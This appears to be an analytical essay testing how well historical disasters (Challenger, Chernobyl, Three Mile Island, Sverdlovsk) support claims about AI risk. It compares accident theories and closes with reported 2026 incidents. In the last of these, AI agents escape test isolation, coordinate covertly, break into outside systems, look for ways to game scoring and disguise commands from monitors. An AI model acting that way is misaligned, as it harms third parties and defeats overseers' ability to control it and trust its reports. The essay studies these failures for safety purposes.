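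In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the pressure to close the joint, but it bent the joint open by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. In a firing motor, such bending would loosen the squeeze on the rings in the first milliseconds after ignition, when it was needed. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause serious trouble, but several engineers at Marshall disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo, which his superior signed, warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and a year later he drafted another. The commission found no reply to either.

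The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On the second flight, that November, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the primary rings. This was the deepest damage ever found to a primary ring in this type of joint on a recovered booster, but nobody mentioned it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. By the end of 1982, managers at Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and the flights continued. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. When gas kept reaching them, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

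The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarizes her idea as people gradually redefining an anomaly as normal. Each step can look reasonable. If a shuttle has returned safely with a scorched O-ring, a similar scorch on the next flight no longer seems unusual.

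Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the final launch, told the commission that he had been comfortable flying with the joint under normal conditions. But in July 1985 he had written to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying "without fear of failure". That same summer, after a backup ring on another joint showed damage, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

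### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at about 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past the primary rings on that flight than on any other. Cold hardens the rubber, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a hard ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A hard ring moves into place more slowly, and by the time it was in place the joint might have opened too far for the backup ring to work.

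That evening Thiokol's engineers presented this case by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, according to testimony to the Rogers Commission. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

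The engineers' evidence had a weakness. A flight launched at 75°F had also leaked soot past an O-ring, so cold was not the only cause. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. In Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol recommended launch when the call resumed.

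Lund later explained that the contractor normally had to convince Marshall that its booster was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have. Five of the six joints of this type on the two boosters held the next morning, so no engineer could have proved beforehand that they would all fail. Requiring that proof meant that a launch that killed seven people was judged safe enough to go ahead.

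The objections went no further up. Four senior officials, including launch director Gene Thomas and the manager of the shuttle program, told the Rogers Commission they had not known that Thiokol had objected. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The next morning hot gas destroyed the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster, and the shuttle was lost about 73 seconds after lift-off.

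### What pressure NASA was under

The space race with the Soviet Union had mostly faded by 1986, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but the Rogers Commission devoted a chapter to other pressures on NASA. The agency had once imagined flying a shuttle every week, and as late as 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which strained its staff and equipment, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986, which the commission doubted it could fly. Much of the pressure came from promises to customers, which turned into a requirement to launch a set number of flights on time each year. Managers also wanted to prove that the shuttle was "operational", although it was still in development.

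The shuttle program was visibly under strain well before the accident. Technicians had taken 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready because there were not enough spares. Many contract employees at Kennedy were working 72 hours a week or more. Ground crew fatigue was a major factor in a serious incident on 6 January, when liquid oxygen was lost less than five minutes before an attempted launch of the shuttle Columbia.

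In one case, the schedule affected what managers knew about Challenger's O-rings, though it didn't make one fail. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. By 19 January, inspectors had found new O-ring erosion on that mission's boosters. The formal review therefore lacked the most recent evidence about the part that failed. Marshall could still have discussed the finding at its own review the day before launch, so the schedule doesn't excuse everyone.

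The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) was harsher. It concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations" and that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and costs ahead of flight safety. The committee included itself among those responsible, because Congress and the White House had made it clear that they wanted "internationally competitive flight costs" soon. The main foreign competitor was Ariane, a European rocket that sold launches to the same satellite owners, but this rivalry was very different from the race to the moon.

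NASA was also Thiokol's customer. Thiokol had won the booster contract in 1973 against three other companies, mainly because its proposal was cheaper. The proposal ranked last of the four for design, but NASA's selection officials decided that the technical problems would be easy to fix. In 1986 the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer". A supplier that depends on one buyer can feel this kind of pressure even when it isn't racing another company.

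Some of the evidence supports Hendrycks and colleagues. The commission questioned everyone involved in the decision and found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for a launch that day. It also investigated a rumour that the White House wanted the crew to speak live during the State of the Union address, and found no such plan. Mason testified that the sharp remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. There was no external pressure in the narrow sense of a politician directly asking for a launch.

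Vaughan's account makes the question harder to answer. She rejected the popular story that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In her view, the people involved were mostly following their organization's rules, and the pressure had become part of those rules and of what everyone thought was normal. She lists production pressure among the features of NASA's culture, along with businesslike efficiency and deference to hierarchy. If she is right, it isn't surprising that participants could honestly deny feeling pushed, because the pressure had become routine to them.

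Hendrycks and colleagues blame the Challenger disaster on a launch culture devoted to "maintaining the pace of launches". Yet their next sentence begins "Despite the absence of competitive pressure". The two sentences are consistent only if "competitive" means racing against a rival. On that reading, NASA was still in a hurry, so Challenger can't show that accidents happen to organizations that aren't.

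### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, describes another sign that something was wrong. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. Feynman noted that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

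Before Challenger, the managers could point to 24 successful flights, as Mulloy did on the telephone, but these were only weak evidence for their risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the estimate of 1 in 100. The chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79 percent if the true risk was 1 in 100, and almost 100 percent if it was 1 in 100,000. The successes therefore favoured the managers' figure by a ratio of less than 1.3 to 1.

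A single loss is much more informative. The engineers' figure implied a 22 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights. The managers' figure implied a chance of about 0.025 percent, nearly 900 times smaller. The shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights is also close to the engineers' figure.

These calculations help explain how intelligent people come to accept deviance as normal. Every safe return feels like a successful test, even when a dangerous design would usually have returned safely too.

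At the published schedule of 24 flights a year, the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 meant losing a shuttle and its crew about once every four years. NASA would have struggled to present that as routine access to space. The schedule therefore made sense only if the engineers were wrong, though this doesn't prove that managers chose the low estimate because they needed it.

### Chernobyl and the test that moved to the night shift

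In their main account of Chernobyl, Hendrycks and colleagues write that an "inadequately prepared night shift crew" mishandled a safety test involving the reactor's cooling system. This is accurate but omits why the night shift was running the test and why the reactor left so little room for error.

If the Chernobyl plant lost its outside electricity supply, diesel generators would power the cooling pumps, but they needed up to a minute to reach full output. The engineers were testing whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam had been cut off, could power the pumps in the meantime. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage fell too fast.

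The test was scheduled for 25 April 1986, during a planned shutdown of the fourth reactor. By early afternoon the operators had reduced the reactor to about half power. Then the grid controller in Kiev asked them to keep supplying electricity. They waited about nine hours, and the night shift took over at midnight, while the reactor's power was still being lowered to the level needed for the test. The request was routine, and nobody forced the crew to go ahead with the test afterwards. But a poorly prepared crew was on duty because of demand for electricity outside the plant, which fits badly with "the absence of external pressures".

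Soon after midnight the power fell almost to nothing. By pulling most of the control rods out of the core, the operators managed to bring it back up to about 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 or more in the test plan. Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going, so removing them speeds the reaction up. The operators had to remove so many because xenon, a gas produced by the reaction, had built up and was also absorbing neutrons.

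Two features of the design made this state extremely dangerous. One was the positive void coefficient. In most Western reactors, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction, so the reaction fades if the water boils away. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the water's main effect on the reaction was to absorb some of them. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and the extra heat made more steam. Other effects kept this in check at normal power, but not at very low power.

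The other feature was the design of the control rods. Most had a section of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with a column of water beneath it. As the rod came down, graphite, which helped the reaction, replaced the neutron-absorbing water at the bottom of the core. For a few seconds, a rod meant to stop the reactor could speed up the reaction there. Almost all the rods were raised, and the operators were about to trigger this effect in nearly all of them at once.

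At 1:23 in the morning, the operators at Chernobyl shut off steam to the turbine. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps it was powering, and more of the cooling water began to boil. Thirty-six seconds later, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button and the control rods started to descend. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds.

### Two official explanations of Chernobyl

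The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, has given two different accounts of who was to blame for Chernobyl. Its 1986 report, INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that August. The panel accepted that the reactor's design had weaknesses, but mainly blamed the operators for a remarkable series of violations. INSAG-1 also introduced the phrase "safety culture" to the nuclear industry, and Hendrycks and colleagues now recommend safety culture to AI developers.

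By 1992 the panel had seen much more Soviet evidence, and in INSAG-7 it shifted most of the emphasis to the design. Some of the supposed violations broke no rule. For example, the regulations did not forbid running the reactor at low power, and they allowed the operators to disable one of the automatic shutdown signals that INSAG-1 had criticized them for blocking. The operators did break the rules by having too few control rods left in the core. But nobody had told them that this limit was essential for a safe shutdown, and the control room had no instrument that promptly showed how many rods were left.

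Others had known about the effect of the rods' graphite sections since 1983, when engineers measured it while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The design organization told other plants about it and said it would restrict how far operators could raise the rods. According to INSAG-7, it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The lessons of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad did not reach the operators at Chernobyl either.

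INSAG-7 still judged that the operators had made serious misjudgements, especially in going ahead with the test at the wrong power and changing the procedure as they went. It also found that safety culture had been lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

Hendrycks and colleagues use both explanations without mentioning that there are two. Their account of the unprepared night shift is closer to INSAG-1. A few pages later, they write that existing safety measures had failed to address "the reactor design flaws and ill-prepared operating procedures", which is closer to INSAG-7. They conclude that a questioning attitude during the test might have prevented the explosion.

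They may be right, since a cautious operator could have called off the test when the power collapsed. But even curious operators would not have discovered a measurement that the designers had not properly passed on. It would have helped more if the designers had asked what had happened to the restrictions they promised in 1983.

### Three Mile Island and Sverdlovsk

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. A maintenance tag hid the indicator lights, and the operators took eight minutes to notice and open the valves. John Kemeny's presidential commission concluded that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, although it did add to the confusion.

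The important valve was a different one, a relief valve above the reactor that opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A reading on another instrument led the operators to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

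Someone had also foreseen the problem at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote to colleagues asking the company to give operators clearer instructions. The operators at Three Mile Island had still not received any when the accident happened more than a year later.

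Three Mile Island is a fairly good example of an accident without competition. Its owner was a private utility, but it had a regional monopoly under state regulation. The company cared about costs, but investigators blamed poor training, a confusing control room and the failure to pass on lessons far more than haste.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the Sverdlovsk leak came "just one month after" Three Mile Island, but the gap was five days. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who investigated the outbreak in the 1990s, used wind records and the victims' movements to date the release to 2 April 1979. The mistake doesn't affect Hendrycks and colleagues' argument.

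Their more important claim is that investigations revealed a procedural failure and poor maintenance. Meselson's group disproved the Soviet story about contaminated meat by establishing that anthrax had drifted downwind from a military compound, but it did not find out what had gone wrong inside. The best-known explanation comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States. He had heard from others that one shift removed a clogged filter and the next started work without replacing it. This is plausible, but the Soviet military never published an investigation that would confirm it.

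Sverdlovsk is also an odd example of an accident without competitive pressure. The compound belonged to a secret weapons programme that existed because of the Cold War, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat military rivalry as a kind of race when they discuss AI. But the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union arguably had no one to race against. It is unknown whether this rivalry made the staff careless on the day of the leak.

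### How a "missing" O-ring changes the lesson

By 2025 the Challenger story had become shorter and less accurate. Grey and Segerie blame the disaster on "a missing O-ring seal" and say engineers had meant the launch to be routine. They cite the Rogers Commission, but it found that the seals were in place at liftoff and that hot gas then destroyed them. The engineers who knew the joint best had spent the previous evening trying to stop the launch.

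The neighboring examples may explain this. Grey and Segerie next cite the Mariner 1 space probe, which they say was lost because of a missing hyphen, and then the OpenAI training run that went wrong because of a flipped sign. A missing seal fits a list of small mistakes with large consequences. They conclude that technology always requires "precision and thorough validation".

Challenger's O-rings had passed their leak check, and managers had known for years that they might not work, so a checklist to catch missing parts would not have addressed the problem. Grey and Segerie define an accident as harm that people cause without realizing the consequences, and they use a separate category, "indifference", for companies that know about a danger and carry on anyway. They put Challenger under accidents and the Ford Pinto under indifference. An accurate account of the O-rings would place Challenger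 somewhere between the two, because the managers knew about the danger but had persuaded themselves that it was acceptable.

### What is left of the argument

The table compares what Hendrycks and colleagues say about pressure in each case with what the fuller record shows.

| Case | Pressure they say was low or absent | Pressure in the record | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Need to outperform rivals | Flight targets, customer commitments, competition over launch costs | Marshall memos from 1977 on; Thiokol's engineers the night before |
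| Chernobyl | International competition; external pressures generally | Grid controller's request, which pushed the test into the night shift | Control-rod measurements at Ignalina, 1983 |
| Three Mile Island | Outside influences | Ordinary concern about costs; no clear link to the accident | Engineer's memo after Davis-Besse, 1978 |
| Sverdlovsk | Competitive pressures | Cold War weapons programme; effect on the leak unknown | None known |

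The broad premise that the organizations were under little outside pressure is false for Challenger, doubtful for Chernobyl and impossible to check for Sverdlovsk. It holds up best for Three Mile Island, but that accident released little radiation and killed nobody at the time, so the clearest example of an accident without outside pressure wasn't a catastrophe.

The record does support a narrower premise, that none of these organizations was in a close race with a rival for the same goal, except possibly the Soviet weapons programme. Chernobyl alone shows that a catastrophic accident can happen without such a race. The conclusion about AI therefore still follows if it is limited to the claim that developers could have a serious accident even if they stopped racing each other. It doesn't follow that a developer with no rivals would be free of pressure.

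NASA put itself under pressure by promising more shuttle flights than it could manage, and its customers and Congress held it to the promise. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that several governments could avoid a race by running a single AI project together. That project would have no competitor, but it would still have funders, deadlines and a director who had promised results. The shuttle program's actual history is a better guide to what could go wrong in such a project than an account in which NASA had no reason to hurry.

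In three of the four cases, someone had also identified the problem in advance. Managers mostly didn't need to suppress the warnings, because the designers of the Chernobyl reactor seem to have forgotten theirs and the one at Babcock & Wilcox never got out of the company. The two American inquiries disagreed about Challenger. The Rogers Commission emphasized failures of communication. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers had failed "to prevent a predictable accident" and hadn't told their superiors what they knew. The House Committee on Science and Technology replied that information about the joint had been "widely available" at every level of shuttle management for a long time, and that the basic problem was years of bad technical judgement.

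This disagreement matters for applying the lesson to AI. If the commission is right, a company can make itself much safer by letting engineers take their concerns directly to its leaders. But if the committee is right, the leaders may hear the warning and still go ahead because the last release went fine. Both explanations are probably partly right, since senior officials knew that the joint had problems but didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed this launch.

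It helps to decide in advance who has the burden of proof. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend requiring AI companies to show that a system is safe before they train or release it, rather than requiring critics to show that it is dangerous. They support this with a comparison to Russian roulette. The telephone call before the Challenger launch would have been a better example, because experienced engineers lost the argument when the burden of proof moved to them.

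These cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how often an unheeded warning ends in disaster. Engineers at NASA and its contractors must have raised many other concerns that weren't followed by an accident, and NASA would never have launched if it had stopped for all of them. The Challenger warning was different because it was specific about the part, the mechanism and the weather, and because acting on it at first seemed to require only a short delay. In the first call that evening, Thiokol's staff had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon.

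## Whether accident theory applies to AI

Engineers working on the shuttle boosters, at Ignalina and at Babcock & Wilcox all recognized the danger beforehand, so better-run organizations might have prevented the accidents that followed. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that good organizations can avoid catastrophe, but they also write that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. They took these two claims from rival groups of social scientists who argued through the 1980s and 1990s.

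### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began his theory in a paper for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island and completed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He wanted to explain accidents in which several small failures, each harmless alone, combine in a way nobody had foreseen. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because the design of some systems makes a disastrous combination likely eventually, however careful the staff are.

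Perrow described two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. For example, one part may serve two purposes, so that its failure disables both, or an instrument may measure the important quantity only indirectly. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, a stalled station holds up the next one and the cause is easy to see.

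The second is tight coupling, meaning there is little slack between one event and the next. The process can't be paused, the steps have to come in a fixed order, and there are few substitutes for anything that breaks. A university is loosely coupled, because one department can have a terrible year while the others carry on teaching.

Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity produces surprises, and tight coupling leaves people no time to recover from them. He also thought the two properties call for opposite kinds of management, because staff who face surprises need freedom to improvise, while a process with no slack needs central control and rehearsed responses.

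Extra safety equipment may not help, because it adds parts that can interact. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate came loose and blocked the coolant. Engineers had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure. Perrow concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons instead of trying to manage them better.

### A reactor, a carrier and a group of AI agents

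Perrow put nuclear reactors near the extreme on both scales. He wrote decades before there were AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools over many steps without a person directing each one. A rough placement looks like this:

| System | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Very complex: heat, pressure and the chain reaction affect one another, and operators know them only through instruments | Very tight: a fault can develop in seconds, and the fuel stays hot after shutdown |
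| Aircraft carrier's flight deck | Fairly complex: aircraft, fuel and weapons share a crowded deck, but the crew can see most of it | Tight during landings, with some slack: a pilot who misses the arresting wires can fly round again |
| AI agents with software tools | Very complex: agents can affect one another through shared software, and nobody can fully explain their choices | Variable: loose if a person approves each step, tight if agents act unattended and faster than people can follow |

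How tightly coupled an agent system is depends largely on the company that runs it. The company can make its agents wait for approval, although this slows them down, whereas reactor operators cannot pause the heat coming from the fuel. Perrow's pessimism therefore applies most strongly to AI systems that companies choose to run unattended.

### Organizations that rarely fail

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied why some hazardous organizations have so few accidents. They looked at air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers, which they called high reliability organizations.

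*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes how aircraft carriers operate safely even though their crews are young and change constantly. Any sailor on deck who sees a hazard can stop flight operations without asking a superior. Orders normally come down through the ranks, but when the deck is busy, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision. This switching between centralized and decentralized control is a direct answer to Perrow, who thought that no organization could be both.

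Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They recommend looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, watching what is actually happening, preparing to recover, and deferring to expertise over seniority. In one of their examples, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent all its airborne planes to land bases until someone found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

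The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so its studies leave out failures, just as a list of disasters leaves out successes. Some of the systems these organizations run may also be less dangerous in Perrow's sense than they look. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Marais, Dulac and Leveson, 2004) points out that air traffic control deliberately keeps aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling but allows fewer flights.

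AI companies would find aircraft carriers hard to copy. A carrier's crew learns by landing the same kinds of aircraft thousands of times, but an AI developer replaces its product every few months with one whose abilities it has yet to discover, so some of last year's lessons may no longer apply.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the safety of American nuclear weapons. The military had given the weapons enormous resources, strict discipline and layers of backup, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. Although this looked like a success for high reliability theory, it was also consistent with Perrow's view that such accidents would be rare. Sagan therefore went through the archives to see whether the backups had worked and whether the commands had learned from their mistakes.

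Sagan found many more close calls than the public record suggested, and some of the backups had caused new dangers. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the radar, the crash could have been mistaken for an attack. Sagan also found that commands had often explained incidents away to protect their reputations, and he concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

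La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had exaggerated the conflict. The Berkeley group had described how certain organizations achieve good records, and had never promised that accidents wouldn't happen.

Critics also object that Perrow's theory is nearly impossible to refute. He didn't say how often accidents should happen or by when, so after forty years without one, supporters can say that it is still to come. He also gave no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), so supporters can always decide that a safe system was never very complex. High reliability theory has much the same problem, because its supporters can stop calling an organization highly reliable after it has a disaster.

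Perrow's idea can be tested by measuring complexity before counting accidents. Frederick Wolf did roughly this for American oil refineries in *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory* (2001), and found that the more complex refineries had more accidental chemical releases. This supports the claim that complexity raises the risk of accidents, but not the claim that accidents are inevitable.

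### Can the overview use both theories?

Hendrycks and colleagues use Perrow to argue that AI accidents will happen and high-reliability research to argue that organizations can keep them from becoming catastrophes. These claims are compatible because a company might have many small accidents and contain all of them. But people need time to act between the accident and the catastrophe, and tight coupling removes that time. The overview's summary of Perrow mentions complexity but leaves out coupling, so the reader doesn't learn when the combined view would fail.

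The two theories also lead to different advice about safeguards. The overview recommends the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect defences cover one another's holes. If three defences each fail one time in 100, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if they all depend on one piece of software that fails one time in 1,000 and disables them all, the combined risk is about one in 1,000, and a fourth defence that uses the same software hardly changes it. Perrow's work is a reason to check what the defences share before adding another.

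Perrow would also have rejected most of the overview's examples as illustrations of his theory. In a 1994 article he described Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal as banal failures by leaders who hadn't tried very hard, not as system accidents. That leaves Three Mile Island, and Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that bad management explains that accident too. If Hopkins is right, the overview's historical cases mostly support its advice about organizations and give little support to the claim that accidents are "inevitable".

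### Differences from a reactor

Some differences between AI and older technologies make AI accidents harder to prevent. Perrow listed poor understanding as one sign of a complex system, and developers understand AI less well than engineers understand reactors. AI systems are also easy to copy, and every copy has the same flaws.

Accident theory is least prepared for the fact that an AI system, unlike a stuck valve, may work against its containment. Suppose again that there are three barriers and that each one stops 99 attempts out of 100. All three fail at once by chance in about one attempt in a million. An agent that can attack the barriers one at a time, and keep its progress, needs about 100 attempts at each, or 300 in total. The numbers are invented, but an agent that searches for weaknesses can make a very unlikely chain of failures quite likely.

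Other differences make AI accidents easier to prevent. A reactor core contains heat and radioactive material whatever the operators do, whereas a model stored on a disk harms nobody. It can do damage only by acting through people, networks or machines, which defenders can also protect. However, engineers know how much radioactive material a core holds, while nobody can calculate the worst case for an AI system in advance, because the harm it can do depends on what it can reach.

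Software is also easy to repair. Changing the control rods in every reactor of one type takes years, while a company can update a model or fix a security hole within days, at least on computers it controls. Developers can also repeat an AI accident under safe conditions, with many small variations, to find out which mistake mattered, which nobody could do with Chernobyl.

### The breaches of 2026

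In 2023 these comparisons were theoretical. By the summer of 2026, two AI companies had reported serious accidents of their own.

The larger one happened at OpenAI, during a test of how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that seemed impossible, and instead of giving up they looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on a shared internal service, used flaws in that service to get online, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

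METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. It didn't, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

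OpenAI had several warnings. Its technical report on the incident dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the shared service to communicate, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They closed the holes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

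The second company, Anthropic, searched for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests, the earliest in April. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. Claude mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. When signs appeared that they were real, one model continued, another convinced itself again that they were simulated, and the newest one stopped.

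Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in these breaches. That rate, about one run in 23,500, is one of the few failure rates in this field with a known denominator. Even at this low rate, the runs breached three organizations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed. The count could be too low, since it includes only what the review detected.

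### What the breaches share with older disasters

| Feature | OpenAI's breach | Anthropic's breaches | Older parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that staff saw beforehand | Yes, from late May | None reported | Challenger |
| Failed isolation | Agents broke through it | Nobody had closed the connection | Sverdlovsk |
| Safety test with reduced protection | Yes | Yes | Chernobyl |
| Schedule pressure | None reported | None reported | Challenger |
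| Deaths | None | None | None at the time at Three Mile Island |

Ignored warnings are the closest match. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. As at NASA, people lower in the organization also knew things that its leaders did not. The responders in June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July outage.

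Both companies were testing their models for danger when the accidents happened, and had left off some of their normal safeguards to measure what the models could do. The Chernobyl crew was also running a safety test with some protections disabled. These cases suggest that a dangerous test needs at least as much protection as the finished product, which matters because Hendrycks and colleagues mostly recommend more testing.

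The evidence on schedule pressure is poor. OpenAI blames the models' training, gaps in monitoring and a weak response to early signs, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding and a lack of checks. Neither mentions a deadline, but companies rarely volunteer that they were rushing, and METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident. The Rogers Commission could question everyone involved in the Challenger launch and decide what to publish. METR's three researchers had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text.

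OpenAI's account of the causes closely resembles Perrow's theory. The technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. The shared service was also a typical source of complexity, because it supplied software, carried messages and provided a route to the internet. But these conditions were not rare. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and agents had been leaving messages since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results.

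The breach was also slow compared with a reactor accident. Three days passed between the agents' new escape and the main attack, which is plenty of time to intervene if somebody is watching. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack, had it been running on these tests. OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve its monitors, so the estimate may be optimistic. Still, high reliability theory explains this accident better than Perrow's theory does, because people had weeks to stop the interactions, even though these were complex enough to surprise everyone.

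In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that resembles practice on aircraft carriers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic's breaches were simpler. One connection that should have been closed was open, and ordinary checks would have found it. Perrow would probably have called this a component failure.

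The older disasters have no equivalent of agents that tamper with the evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, there were small stretches where an agent had disguised which command it was running. An indicator light misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but only because of its design. Monitoring an AI system is harder if the system can alter the readings. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat, and this difficulty may be one reason why.

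### Chernobyl as a warning shot

People also mention Chernobyl because they expect an AI disaster of that size to frighten governments into regulating before something worse happens. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *TASRA*, said in a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that the head of a leading AI company had privately told him a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was the best case, because nothing else would make governments act. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the details.

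The argument requires that the first big accident be survivable, that people agree AI caused it, and that the response deal with the real cause before a larger accident arrives. The timing is the easiest part to doubt. If a system that could cause a Chernobyl-scale accident is only slightly less capable than one that could cause a global catastrophe, there may be little time between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues write that regulators should act before a catastrophe and not wait for rules "written in blood".

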